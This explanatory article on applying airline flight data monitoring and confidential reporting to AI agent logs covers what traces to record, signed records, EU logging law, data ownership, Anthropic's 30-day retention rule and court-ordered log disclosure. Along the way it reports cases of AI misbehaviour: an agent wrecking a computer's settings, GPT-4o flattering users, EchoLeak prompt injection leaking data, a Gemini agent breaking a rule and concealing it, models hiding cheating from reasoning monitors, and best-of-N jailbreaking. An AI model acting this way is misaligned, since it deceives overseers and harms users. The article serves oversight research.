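# Analysing operational logs from deployed AI systems, with protection for the people who report problems

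## How airlines learn from ordinary flights, and the proposal to do the same for AI

Flight data monitoring is the routine analysis of data from ordinary airline flights to find hazards before they cause an accident. Airlines pair it with confidential reporting, in which pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report problems to a body that keeps their names secret, under a promise that nobody will use the report to punish them. Together, these practices let an airline learn from the great majority of its flights, on which nothing bad happens. Since 2018, researchers, policy groups and, more recently, technology companies have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence.

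AI systems already produce the records required for this kind of analysis. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, defines a log as any record that arises from using an AI system, such as what the user typed, what the model answered, the reasoning it wrote out along the way, the commands it issued, and the time of each. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. A trace is the ordered log of one run of an agent, with its messages, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. It is roughly equivalent to an aircraft's recording of a single flight.

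### Flight data monitoring

Flight recorders began as a way to explain crashes. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025) traces them to the hussenograph, which two French engineers invented in 1939 to record altitude and speed on photographic film, and to the combined data and voice recorder that the Australian scientist David Warren had designed by 1958. Investigators open these recorders after accidents, which almost never happen at any one airline. Flight data monitoring, which American airlines call flight operational quality assurance (FOQA), uses the same kind of data from flights without accidents.

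*Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), a guide still in force from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the procedure step by step. The aircraft carries a quick access recorder, which is easier to download than the crash recorder and may store more than 2,000 measurements, from airspeed to engine settings. Maintenance staff collect the data every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits it wirelessly. Software then compares the recording with limits the airline has chosen. It might flag every approach on which the aircraft descended faster than 1,000 feet per minute, or every turn in which it banked beyond 45 degrees, and class banks beyond 60 degrees as more serious.

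Analysts call each crossing of a limit an exceedance, and they check the context before treating it as a problem. For example, a large deviation from the runway's guidance beam may only mean that the crew was deliberately sidestepping to a parallel runway. Airlines also use a second method that needs no limits. The software takes one value from every flight, such as the highest airspeed on final approach, and plots the distribution so that analysts can see what is normal and when it starts to shift.

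The FAA guide says pooled data is more useful than the detailed record of any single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. Its example is the average maximum descent rate below 2,000 feet, sorted by airport and by aircraft type. If every type descends too fast at one airport, the problem is probably the airport or its procedures; if only one type does, the problem may be the aircraft. The remedy may be a change in training, a new procedure or redesigned equipment.

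Sometimes the flight data is not enough and somebody has to ask the crew. The software hides the crew's identity at the first stage of processing. Only the gatekeeper, usually a working airline captain chosen by the pilots' association, can restore it, and only for a limited time. No one may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot.

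By 1993 more than 25 airlines outside the United States were running such programmes. The FAA began a trial in 1995. Airlines and pilots' unions liked the results but told the FAA they would stop taking part unless it wrote protection into the regulations. Congress ordered it to do so in April 2000, and the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) is the rule that followed. Under this rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In exchange, the airline sends the FAA aggregate data and reports its corrective actions. The FAA still does not require these programmes, but all the major US carriers have one, as do more than 150 carriers worldwide, according to Werfelman. Some regulators go further. The Uganda Civil Aviation Authority tells its airlines that flight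 data programmes must be non-punitive and must protect the sources of the data, citing the safety-management annex of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency.

### Confidential reporting

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same spot and narrowly cleared the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on 15 April 1976, to these events.

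The earlier flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. It could have taught nearly the same lesson as the crash, and it killed no one, but near misses can easily go unreported. ASRS tries to encourage people to report them. The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA recognised its own enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. Regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, with stated exceptions. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after clipping the corner of controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Filing promptly gave him limited immunity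 for the violation.

ASRS reports are confidential but not anonymous, meaning that only the body that receives a report knows who wrote it. A NASA analyst reads each report, removes whatever could identify the reporter, and may send an alert to an organisation that can fix the problem. The system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts in February 2026, and it has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) points out that removing names and particulars makes it hard for researchers to go back and examine a specific event.

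US airlines must also offer staff a confidential, non-punitive way to report problems. Many of these schemes follow an FAA model, the Aviation Safety Action Program. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a committee that includes an FAA inspector typically reviews pilots' reports every month. The rules limit how the FAA may use what it learns from the reports.

### One landing, from both sides

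An approach is stable when the aircraft is lined up with the runway, at the right speed, with wheels and flaps down, well before it lands. The criteria NASA printed in a 2019 issue of its newsletter for pilots include a speed within 10 knots of the target and a descent no faster than 1,000 feet per minute. A crew that exceeds these limits must abandon the landing, climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. Kaya and Sujan cite industry figures for 2012 to 2016 in which 61% of accidents happened during approach and landing, and 16% of those involved an unstable approach.

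The same newsletter carries a first officer's report of a visual approach to Portland, Maine. Only the report is public, but it is detailed enough to show what a recorder would have stored. The aircraft descended towards 1,500 feet at 180 knots and made a late, hard left turn. At 1,000 feet above the ground, a chime sounded because the landing gear was still up. The aircraft levelled off in the turn, the crew lowered the gear and set the flaps within seconds, and it landed normally. Monitoring software would very probably have flagged the late gear, and an analyst could have seen that the crew should have gone around instead of landing.

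The recording could not have explained why the pilots carried on. The first officer, who was flying, had few hours and had never flown this approach, which requires the pilot to turn between certain islands. The captain, who said he had flown it many times, agreed when the first officer pointed out two islands, but he had different ones in mind. In the confusion, both forgot to lower the landing gear. The first officer considered a go-around but decided against it because the captain seemed content to land. An airline with only the data might have sent out a reminder about landing gear. The report reveals a different problem, the difficulty a junior pilot can have in overruling a senior one, which none of the 2,000 measurements covers.

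A crew member's report cannot show how often something happens, but flight recorder data can. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Bordenave describes a US Air Force case in which recorders on KC-135 tanker aircraft captured more than 85,000 approaches over a year, 12% of them unstable. At Lajes airfield in the Azores, 20.8% were unstable, and the main trigger was excessive speed. Bordenave says the recorder data does not explain why. The likely reason was strong, gusty wind, based on weather records and a warning in the airfield guide. Wind can be checked in separate records, but a first officer's deference to the captain goes unrecorded unless the first officer writes it down.

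Airlines treat both kinds of evidence as part of safety assurance, the continuing work of showing that a system in use is acceptably safe. ICAO defines safety assurance as one of the four parts of a safety management system. The National Academies explain that approval before service cannot replace it because some hazards appear only in real operation, and others arise years later when conditions change around a system that had been safe. The work is harder than the procedure suggests, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that participants at a 2026 industry forum described organisations that are "data rich and insight poor".

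### The proposal for AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. The first attempts to borrow from aviation focused on collecting incidents. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, using aviation and nuclear power as models, and it grew into a public catalogue built largely from accounts by outsiders. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that the other half of the plan, for companies and governments to contribute their own records, has not worked out as hoped.

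Others asked for a confidential channel, which a public catalogue lacks. In August 2022 the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* proposed one confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns and another for users and people affected by AI. Kris Shrishak's article on AI near misses, which *Certified Safe* (2024) lists among the early calls, told its readers to "look to the skies". In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists published a design for a voluntary federal reporting hub, modelled partly on ASRS. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an American policy group, pointed out that without legal guarantees for people who report incidents, existing databases mostly store incidents that the press has already found.

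Near misses have been difficult to regulate, because a law requiring companies to report every one would produce more reports than the regulator could handle. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than formal incident reporting does. This is close to the airline arrangement, though the argument comes from the companies that would otherwise have to report. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying AI make near misses easy to report, protect people who escalate them, and turn what they learn into new tests and procedures.

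James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, made the fullest proposal in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (October 2024). He asks for a report button in every AI interface. Clicking it would send the problem both to the company and to a new body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of airlines, unions and agencies formed in 1997 whose members agreed not to compete on safety. The new body would also collect and analyse data from AI systems, as airlines do with flight data. Higgins, who wrote before the fatal airliner collision at Washington in January 2025, credits the airlines' approach with helping to bring a passenger's risk of death on a US airline below 1 in 98 million. How much it helped is hard to establish, and NASA says the accidents its own system has prevented are unknowable.

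Of these proposals, only Higgins's calls for routine analysis as well as reports. It covers the analysis in one sentence, leaving open who would hold the data and what the software would compare it with. Builders of "flight recorders" for AI have mostly been thinking of the crash recorder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that developers should keep an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can work out why an incident happened. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia discussed SAFE, a planned incident exchange modelled on ASRS. He called the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its commands, "the flight recorder". *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder" that seals each agent run into a signed file for later inspection or replay. Such recordings help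 after something has gone wrong, but learning from ordinary runs requires somebody to examine those too.

### Where AI differs from aviation

When a gatekeeper telephones a captain about a flight, the captain can describe what happened first-hand. Many agent runs have no such witness, because a person sets the task and returns only for the result, or another program sets it and nobody looks at all. The National Academies expect a milder form of this problem in aviation, where pilots who sit further from the controls are less well placed to notice that something is wrong. They suggest asking different people for reports, asking them different questions, and recording more data to fill the gaps. An agent's trace includes written reasoning, which no flight recorder has, and this may partly explain why the agent acted as it did. But the model can leave out what actually drove its choice, and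 there is no co-pilot to contradict it. Confidential reports about AI will have to come mainly from engineers, reviewers and customers, who seldom watched the run in question.

Agent traces are also harder to anonymise than flight data. Airspeed and bank angle contain no information about passengers, and they remain useful after an airline removes the details that identify the flight, date and crew. A trace may contain a customer's medical question or unreleased source code, and analysts often need that private content to judge whether the agent behaved well. The closest equivalent in aviation is cockpit audio, and the National Academies report that requests to share it raise serious concerns about privacy and labour relations. Some AI customers also have contracts requiring zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. *Incident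 Analysis for AI Agents* accepts that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases.

Flight data monitoring also depends on the aircraft staying the same. Bordenave's 12% is a meaningful baseline because one type of tanker flew for a year under one set of procedures. Flight-critical software is also expensive to change once regulators have certified it. AI companies alter their models, or the instructions and tools around them, every few weeks. The FAA guide allows three to six months between an airline's first recorded data and the official start of its programme. An AI provider that took that long might replace its system before finishing the baseline.

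The airline's gatekeeper and NASA's analysts are backed by regulations in which the enforcing agency limits its own enforcement powers. No agency has done that for AI. Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, meaning legal or contractual protection for those who disclose a problem in good faith, and that its drafters are relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information. Current law discourages disclosure. McGregor warns that if a company writes an honest account of how its system hurt someone, the plaintiff may be able to use it as evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reports from liability under the European Union's AI Act and to create independent investigators. A reader commenting on Accascina's article objected that legislators may be unwilling to offer AI companies immunity. The same reader noted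 that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray on their screens whether or not its pilot files a report, a check that AI lacks.

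## What to record

Operators have to choose what an agent's log will record before the agent runs, as airlines do with flight recorders before takeoff, because nobody can add a measurement afterwards. In 2024 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent went on to change the computer's settings until the machine was unusable. Because nobody was watching, only a log could show how a request to connect had led to this.

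A log has to contain enough information for someone who was not there to work out what the agent did and why. Working out why is harder, because the same action can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which cites the Shlegeris case, adapts a method from aviation. Investigators use the method to trace an accident from a pilot's error back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. For agents, the paper distinguishes three kinds of cause.

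System factors, which are in place before the task begins, include the model's training, its system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts in front of every conversation) and the harness. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. Nobody could have worked that out from a single conversation without a history of what had changed.

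Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page containing hidden instructions. For example, a customer service agent may normally look up a customer's past orders before giving advice. If the order system limits how often the agent can query it, some customers will get generic advice instead. Someone reading only the conversation would suspect the agent was careless, but the order system's error message would show that the agent had reached the query limit.

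Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handles the information available to it. It may overlook or misunderstand something, choose a bad plan, or carry out a good plan badly. For example, an agent adding payments to a website might miss code that already does part of the job, or fail to realise that a subscription means charging the customer every month. The term covers only flaws that show in the agent's output or behaviour, and doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. System and contextual factors usually cause these errors, so an investigation that ends at "the agent misunderstood" is probably incomplete.

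The framework then matches records to causes. The user's prompt and any outside material the agent read help identify contextual factors. Logs from the harness and the history of changes to the system help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning and its actions help identify all three kinds of cause, and they are almost the only evidence of cognitive errors.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, with times and identifiers. For each new version of the model, they should also list what changed in its training and harness. For each tool, they should record what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, and the state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Investigators may want to rerun the task, which requires the exact model version and settings such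 as the random seed. An incident report needs much less and can use redacted extracts, provided the full log is still available.

### A coding agent deletes the wrong files

Suppose a developer has two folders. `output_old` holds files that a program can regenerate in minutes, and `output_final` holds the only copy of a year's results. The developer asks a coding agent to clear out the old output. The agent runs a command that deletes every folder whose name begins with "output", including `output_final`.

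A complete trace would probably explain this quickly. Remove any one of five records, and at least two explanations fit what is left.

| Missing record | Question nobody can answer | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Did the developer ask the agent to delete the old output, or all of it? | The agent either misread a clear request or obeyed a careless one. |
| Tool call | Did the agent order the deletion of both folders, or of one? | If it ordered only one, the fault is in the tool. |
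| Permission | Did the agent have access to `output_final`, or did it get around a restriction? | The first is a mistake in the setup. The second is much more serious. |
| Model version | Did the agent behave this way before the last update? | Without the version, nobody can group this case with similar ones or rerun it properly. |
| Human approval | Did the developer approve the command? | If so, the approval step failed as well as the agent. |

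Some of these records need more detail than a company might expect. If a developer approves a command that turns out to be a mistake, a log that contains only the word "approved" is not much help. If the developer saw the full command, the mistake was partly theirs, but if the screen showed only "Tidy up output folders?", they had no real chance to catch it. The log therefore has to include the text on the screen as well as the click. It also has to include the permissions as they stood at that moment, because somebody may tighten them later.

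It also helps to record the tool's reply. Perhaps the agent first tried to delete only `output_old`, got an error because another program was using the folder, and then tried a broader command. Without the error message, the agent looks reckless from the start, and an engineer could miss that it broadens its commands when a narrow one fails, which is a habit worth testing for.

The company that runs the model will not have all of this. The user often holds the permission settings, the list of accounts the agent could reach and the details of installed software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests asking users to send such details voluntarily, as many software packages already do. None of these records would show that `output_final` was the only copy. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on EU data protection law, says that logs help to find technical faults,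 but that seeing the harm requires talking to the people who operate the system and the people it affects.

### Whose agent acted, and whether to trust the record

Now suppose the folders were on a client's server. The client's records would show that someone logged in with the developer's account and deleted two folders. Those records would look the same whether the developer or an agent ran the command, and they would not identify the model. Attribution means identifying which agent took an action and which people are responsible for that agent.

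*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format that would help. It is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and the February version was set to expire on 29 August 2026. Each record must name the model and its provider, and can also name the agent software and, separately, the recording tool. The entries follow in order, and each is a message, a tool call, a tool result, reasoning or a system event. A shared identifier can link each tool call to its result. For code, an optional part attributes each range of lines to a human, an AI, a mixture or an unknown author, though the drafters have not yet checked this part against real sessions.

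With such a record, the client could learn which model deleted the folders, but would need more information to find out who was responsible. The format requires the name of the model's provider but does not require a field identifying the customer who put the agent to work. A message marked "user" may come from a person or from another agent, so the label does not prove that a human asked for anything. The format also has no dedicated entry for human approval. Each company would have to log it as a system event under its own label, which would make approvals hard to compare across companies. Companies could fix these gaps by adding extra fields, which the format allows, but the draft does not require them to. The client would also have to get the record from the developer's side, which holds it.

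The developer's company would have a motive to edit the record before handing it over, so Birkholz and colleagues add a digital signature. The company's software combines the finished record with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the record, and the check fails if even one character has changed since signing. This makes the record tamper-evident, meaning that the signature reveals changes but doesn't prevent them.

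Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge several limits of signatures. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the contents are true or were changed before signing. The signer also supplies the times, so a dishonest company could backdate an entry. Somebody who steals the key can forge records, and a company can disown a genuine record by claiming that its key was stolen. An outside party can address several of these problems by keeping a list to which entries can only be added and issuing a dated receipt for each record. The company then cannot deny that the record existed on that date, although it could still have falsified the record beforehand.

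Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent which controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. In the example, an agent with permission to delete any folder on the machine could delete a log stored there too, even by accident. It is safer for a separate program to do the recording and send each entry somewhere the agent cannot reach.

### The model's written reasoning

Even an accurate log can only preserve what the model wrote. This written reasoning is the most informative record of why an agent acted, but it is also the easiest to make unreliable.

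EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows why a model's reasoning is worth recording. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the public accounts leave two explanations open. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a request from the user, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first explanation would call for better ways of separating trusted text from untrusted text, while the second would point to a problem with the model's training. The public has not seen Copilot's reasoning, which might have settled the question.

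In another case, outsiders did see some reasoning. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a currency-conversion agent built from an official Google tutorial. After a tool returned something unexpected, the agent broke an explicit rule in its system prompt and concealed this in its answer to the user. In its reasoning, the model had recognised the rule, identified a refusal as the way to comply, and considered how to hide the violation. This is strong evidence if the reasoning is quoted fairly, but the post relies on summaries of the reasoning. One reader objected that such summaries are usually vague and that it is easy to pick quotations to suit any theory. Some providers encrypt the reasoning, so an auditor can read it only if the provider cooperates.

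Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can leave out what drove its choice, and training can make this worse. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for thinking about cheating can teach it to hide those thoughts and keep cheating.

If worrying passages in a model's reasoning become rarer after an update, the model may be behaving better or it may have stopped writing such things down, and analysts cannot tell which from the reasoning alone. A log therefore needs a full record of actions that does not depend on the model's own account. Birkholz and colleagues list mismatches between reasoning and actions among the anomalies their format should help to detect. The change history should also note any training that put pressure on the reasoning, intentionally or not, so that later analysts know how far to trust it.

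For now, reasoning is still worth recording. In its safety report on the Argon model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google ranks the monitoring of reasoning among its most effective techniques and urges other companies to keep reasoning readable. To preserve its ability to monitor reasoning, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitoring programs. On thezvi's reading of the report, Argon can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. An agent doing difficult work may therefore need to write out its plans, but this gives less assurance about easy tasks, such as deleting a folder.

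### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duties to keep logs. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must monitor them according to the provider's instructions, report serious incidents, and also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

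None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because legislators chose fixed dates and did not tie them to the publication of technical standards. It also points out that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

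Even after the duties take effect, the company will decide much of what the log contains. The Act lists specific fields only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to purposes such as identifying risks. A company could plausibly meet that requirement without storing the text its approval screen displayed. Software development is not on the high-risk list, so the Act would not normally require a log for the coding agent in the example.

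For makers of the largest general-purpose models, the duty to report serious incidents was not postponed. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, they would describe the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it, but how much they can reconstruct depends on what they chose to log.

Six months is also fairly short compared with other industries. The payment card industry's security standard requires 12 months, with the latest three immediately available, and US federal rules require 12 months of active storage and a further 18 in an archive. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months for agent records. AI companies have often kept records for much less time. In 2025 Anthropic's default was 30 days, or up to two years for conversations that broke its rules, and it stored nothing for customers with zero data retention. Thirty days may be enough for a deleted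 folder, which somebody will soon miss, but it is too short for a subtle error in a company's accounts that nobody finds until the end of the year.

Longer storage conflicts with data protection law, under which companies should keep no more personal data than they need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes keeping logs longer only where an incident is more likely or would be more serious, for example when an agent can spend a user's money. Birkholz and colleagues suggest deleting the personal content after the minimum period but keeping a digital fingerprint of it. The fingerprint can prove that a copy held by someone else is genuine, but it cannot restore the content if no copy survives.

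### Models on users' own machines

All of this assumes that some company can keep the log. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, there is often no such company. When the model runs on a user's own computer, the prompts, reasoning and tool calls never reach the developer. The developer may not even know which version is running, since users can retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

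*Beyond Training*, which rates 20 ways of governing AI systems in use, treats this as a gap in its coverage because its ratings rest on evidence from commercial providers. It discusses a proposal for cloud companies to keep records on the customers who rent their computers. Those records could cover an open-weight model on a rented server, at least by showing who rented the server and when, but not a model on a laptop at home, where no cloud company is involved.

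The gap includes some of the most harmful uses. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that locally run models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A criminal who released such a worm would have no reason to keep a trace. Investigators would have to rely on evidence from victims' machines and network records, which might show what the worm did but would probably contain little of its reasoning.

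Ordinary users are a more hopeful case, because the harness on a developer's laptop can save a complete trace, including reasoning that a commercial provider might have summarised or encrypted. If the agent that deleted `output_final` had been running on a local model, the developer could have had an excellent record of the incident, but nobody else would have known it existed. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should be easier and should extend along the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the people who deploy it. This would bring in some of the failures, but the uneventful runs would stay on users' machines, so nobody could tell whether an agent deletes the wrong folder once in a hundred tasks or once in a million.

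## Who owns the logs and who may use them

A complete trace is useful only to someone who has the right to read it, and one trace can involve many people. Suppose a dental clinic has built a booking agent on another company's model. A patient asks the agent to move her appointment because her brother is in hospital, and a receptionist approves the change. The model's developer wants to use the trace to find faults in the model, the clinic considers it a business record, and the patient considers it a private message. The trace mentions the illness of her brother, who has never used the service. It also shows how long the receptionist spent checking the change, which she may not want her manager to know.

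Most legal systems have no general property right in information, so nobody owns a trace the way people own cars. Contracts and court rulings still use the word "ownership", but with different meanings. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of what its models write for them. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a US ruling of 5 January 2026 that this ownership did not make a user's work secret, because she had voluntarily shared the work with OpenAI by developing it on OpenAI's service. On the same day, another judge treated OpenAI's legal ownership of its ChatGPT logs as uncontested, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The rulings are compatible, since a user can own a text while the company owns the record that contains it. In practice, the right to use a trace depends mostly on who holds a copy, what contracts they have agreed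 to, and what data protection law allows.

Under European Union law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A processor handles the data for the controller and must follow the controller's instructions. A payroll firm, for example, is a processor for the employers whose staff it pays. If it used the salary figures to sell loans, it would become a controller for that purpose and would need its own legal grounds. The same applies to a model developer that handles data for the clinic and then decides to study it for its own purposes. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so contracts and companies' privacy policies settle more of these questions there.

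### Consumer chats, business agents and internal agents

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude on a personal account, the developer runs both the model and the product, so it holds the log and is the controller. It must tell users in its privacy policy what it will do with their conversations, and users in the EU can ask for a copy or deletion, or object to some uses. For safety work, the developer would probably rely on legitimate interests. This legal basis allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if it has a real need and the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

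The developer's safety analyst can therefore normally read consumer chats to investigate a fault or enforce the usage rules. EU law requires stronger grounds for using health information, often explicit consent. A user might consent to the use of her own health information, but a sick relative she mentions has had no chance to consent, and an analyst can't tell which chats mention such relatives until a person or program has read them. Giving the chats to outside researchers would be a further use that the developer would have to justify separately.

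The clinic's booking agent reaches the model through an API, which lets one company's software use another's model. The clinic is normally the controller and the developer its processor. The clinic's harness can store the whole trace, including the receptionist's approval, while the developer receives only what the harness sends to the model and what the model returns. The clinic's analysts may study the traces for the purposes the clinic has told its patients about, but the developer's analysts may do only what the contract permits, usually looking for abuse. Anthropic, for example, excludes business customers from its research pilot.

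When a business rents a model through a cloud company, that company may also have access to the business's content. AWS's *Data retention* describes settings that let Amazon review a customer's content, and others that also let Amazon share it with the model's developer. Customers must allow at least Amazon's review to use Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

This division of rights makes faults in the model hard to find. If a flaw makes booking agents cancel the wrong appointment once in 50,000 requests, each clinic may see one case in several years and blame its own staff. The developer could find the pattern because its servers handle the requests from every clinic, but it may have no right to look.

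When an employer gives its staff an internal agent, such as a coding agent for a bank's programmers, the employer is the controller and usually holds the fullest log. If it also runs the model on its own machines, nobody else has a copy. Its analysts don't need another company's permission, but they still have to protect any customer data in the traces. AI developers have a further advantage with the agents their own staff use, because they can trace a fault back to the model's training.

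Employees have the most to lose from an internal log. A trace can reveal that a programmer approved forty commands in a row too quickly to have read them. That is valuable safety evidence, but a manager could also use it in a performance review. European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring by their employer, so the employer generally needs other legal grounds. In Germany, the employee-elected works council has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A system that stores agent traces under employees' names would very probably count.

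### Zero data retention and Anthropic's 30-day rule

Some business customers avoid the question of what the developer may do with their data by insisting that it keep none. Under zero data retention, the developer can still check each request automatically as it arrives, but can't compare it with earlier ones.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs for 30 days for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and for their successors. Fable uses the same underlying model as Mythos but is generally available and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose chats the company already stored.

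Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. The whole series is obviously an attack, even though each attempt may look like an ordinary refused request. Attackers can also spread espionage and extortion campaigns over many requests.

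By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access leaves an entry in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted in a report that customers used to having none of their data stored would dislike the policy. It also saw a risk to its business if competitors did not follow. Customers did complain on social media. OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention on its most advanced models and is testing a method that would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing.

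Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) summarises what businesses told the company. Many understood the security argument but could not easily accept the rule, especially in regulated industries. A firm that lets a new outside company store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms are also subject to laws that limit who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to do any human review.

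The solution Anthropic worked out with more than 100 customers keeps the 30-day period but lets each customer store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company, will scan the data from time to time for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, the customer receives an alert with details from the conversation and decides what to do. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the conversation.

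An early version of the system began to reach customers in late November. Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. This arrangement is temporary, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company may change or withdraw it.

The compromise meets most of the objections about confidentiality, but it would do little to find the clinic's cancelled appointments. Anthropic's September announcement mentions agents that behave destructively on their own, but the signals it lists are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. An ordinary mistake by a booking agent would produce neither. Even when the software raises an alert, Anthropic can't examine the run to see whether its model was at fault, and would depend on the customer to investigate and share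 the findings.

### When a court demands the logs

Anyone who stores logs may have to hand them to a court, whatever they promised their users. The best-known example is the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train models. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reports that Wang lifted this requirement for new chats on 9 October 2025. The logs OpenAI had already saved under the order stayed accessible, and it still had to keep data from accounts the New York Times had flagged.

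A separate order required OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats. The news organisations had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's figure of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only chats involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Chats that reproduce no articles may still help to show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which matters to OpenAI's defence. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought it was protected well enough by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material. He also noted that users had given their chats to OpenAI voluntarily.

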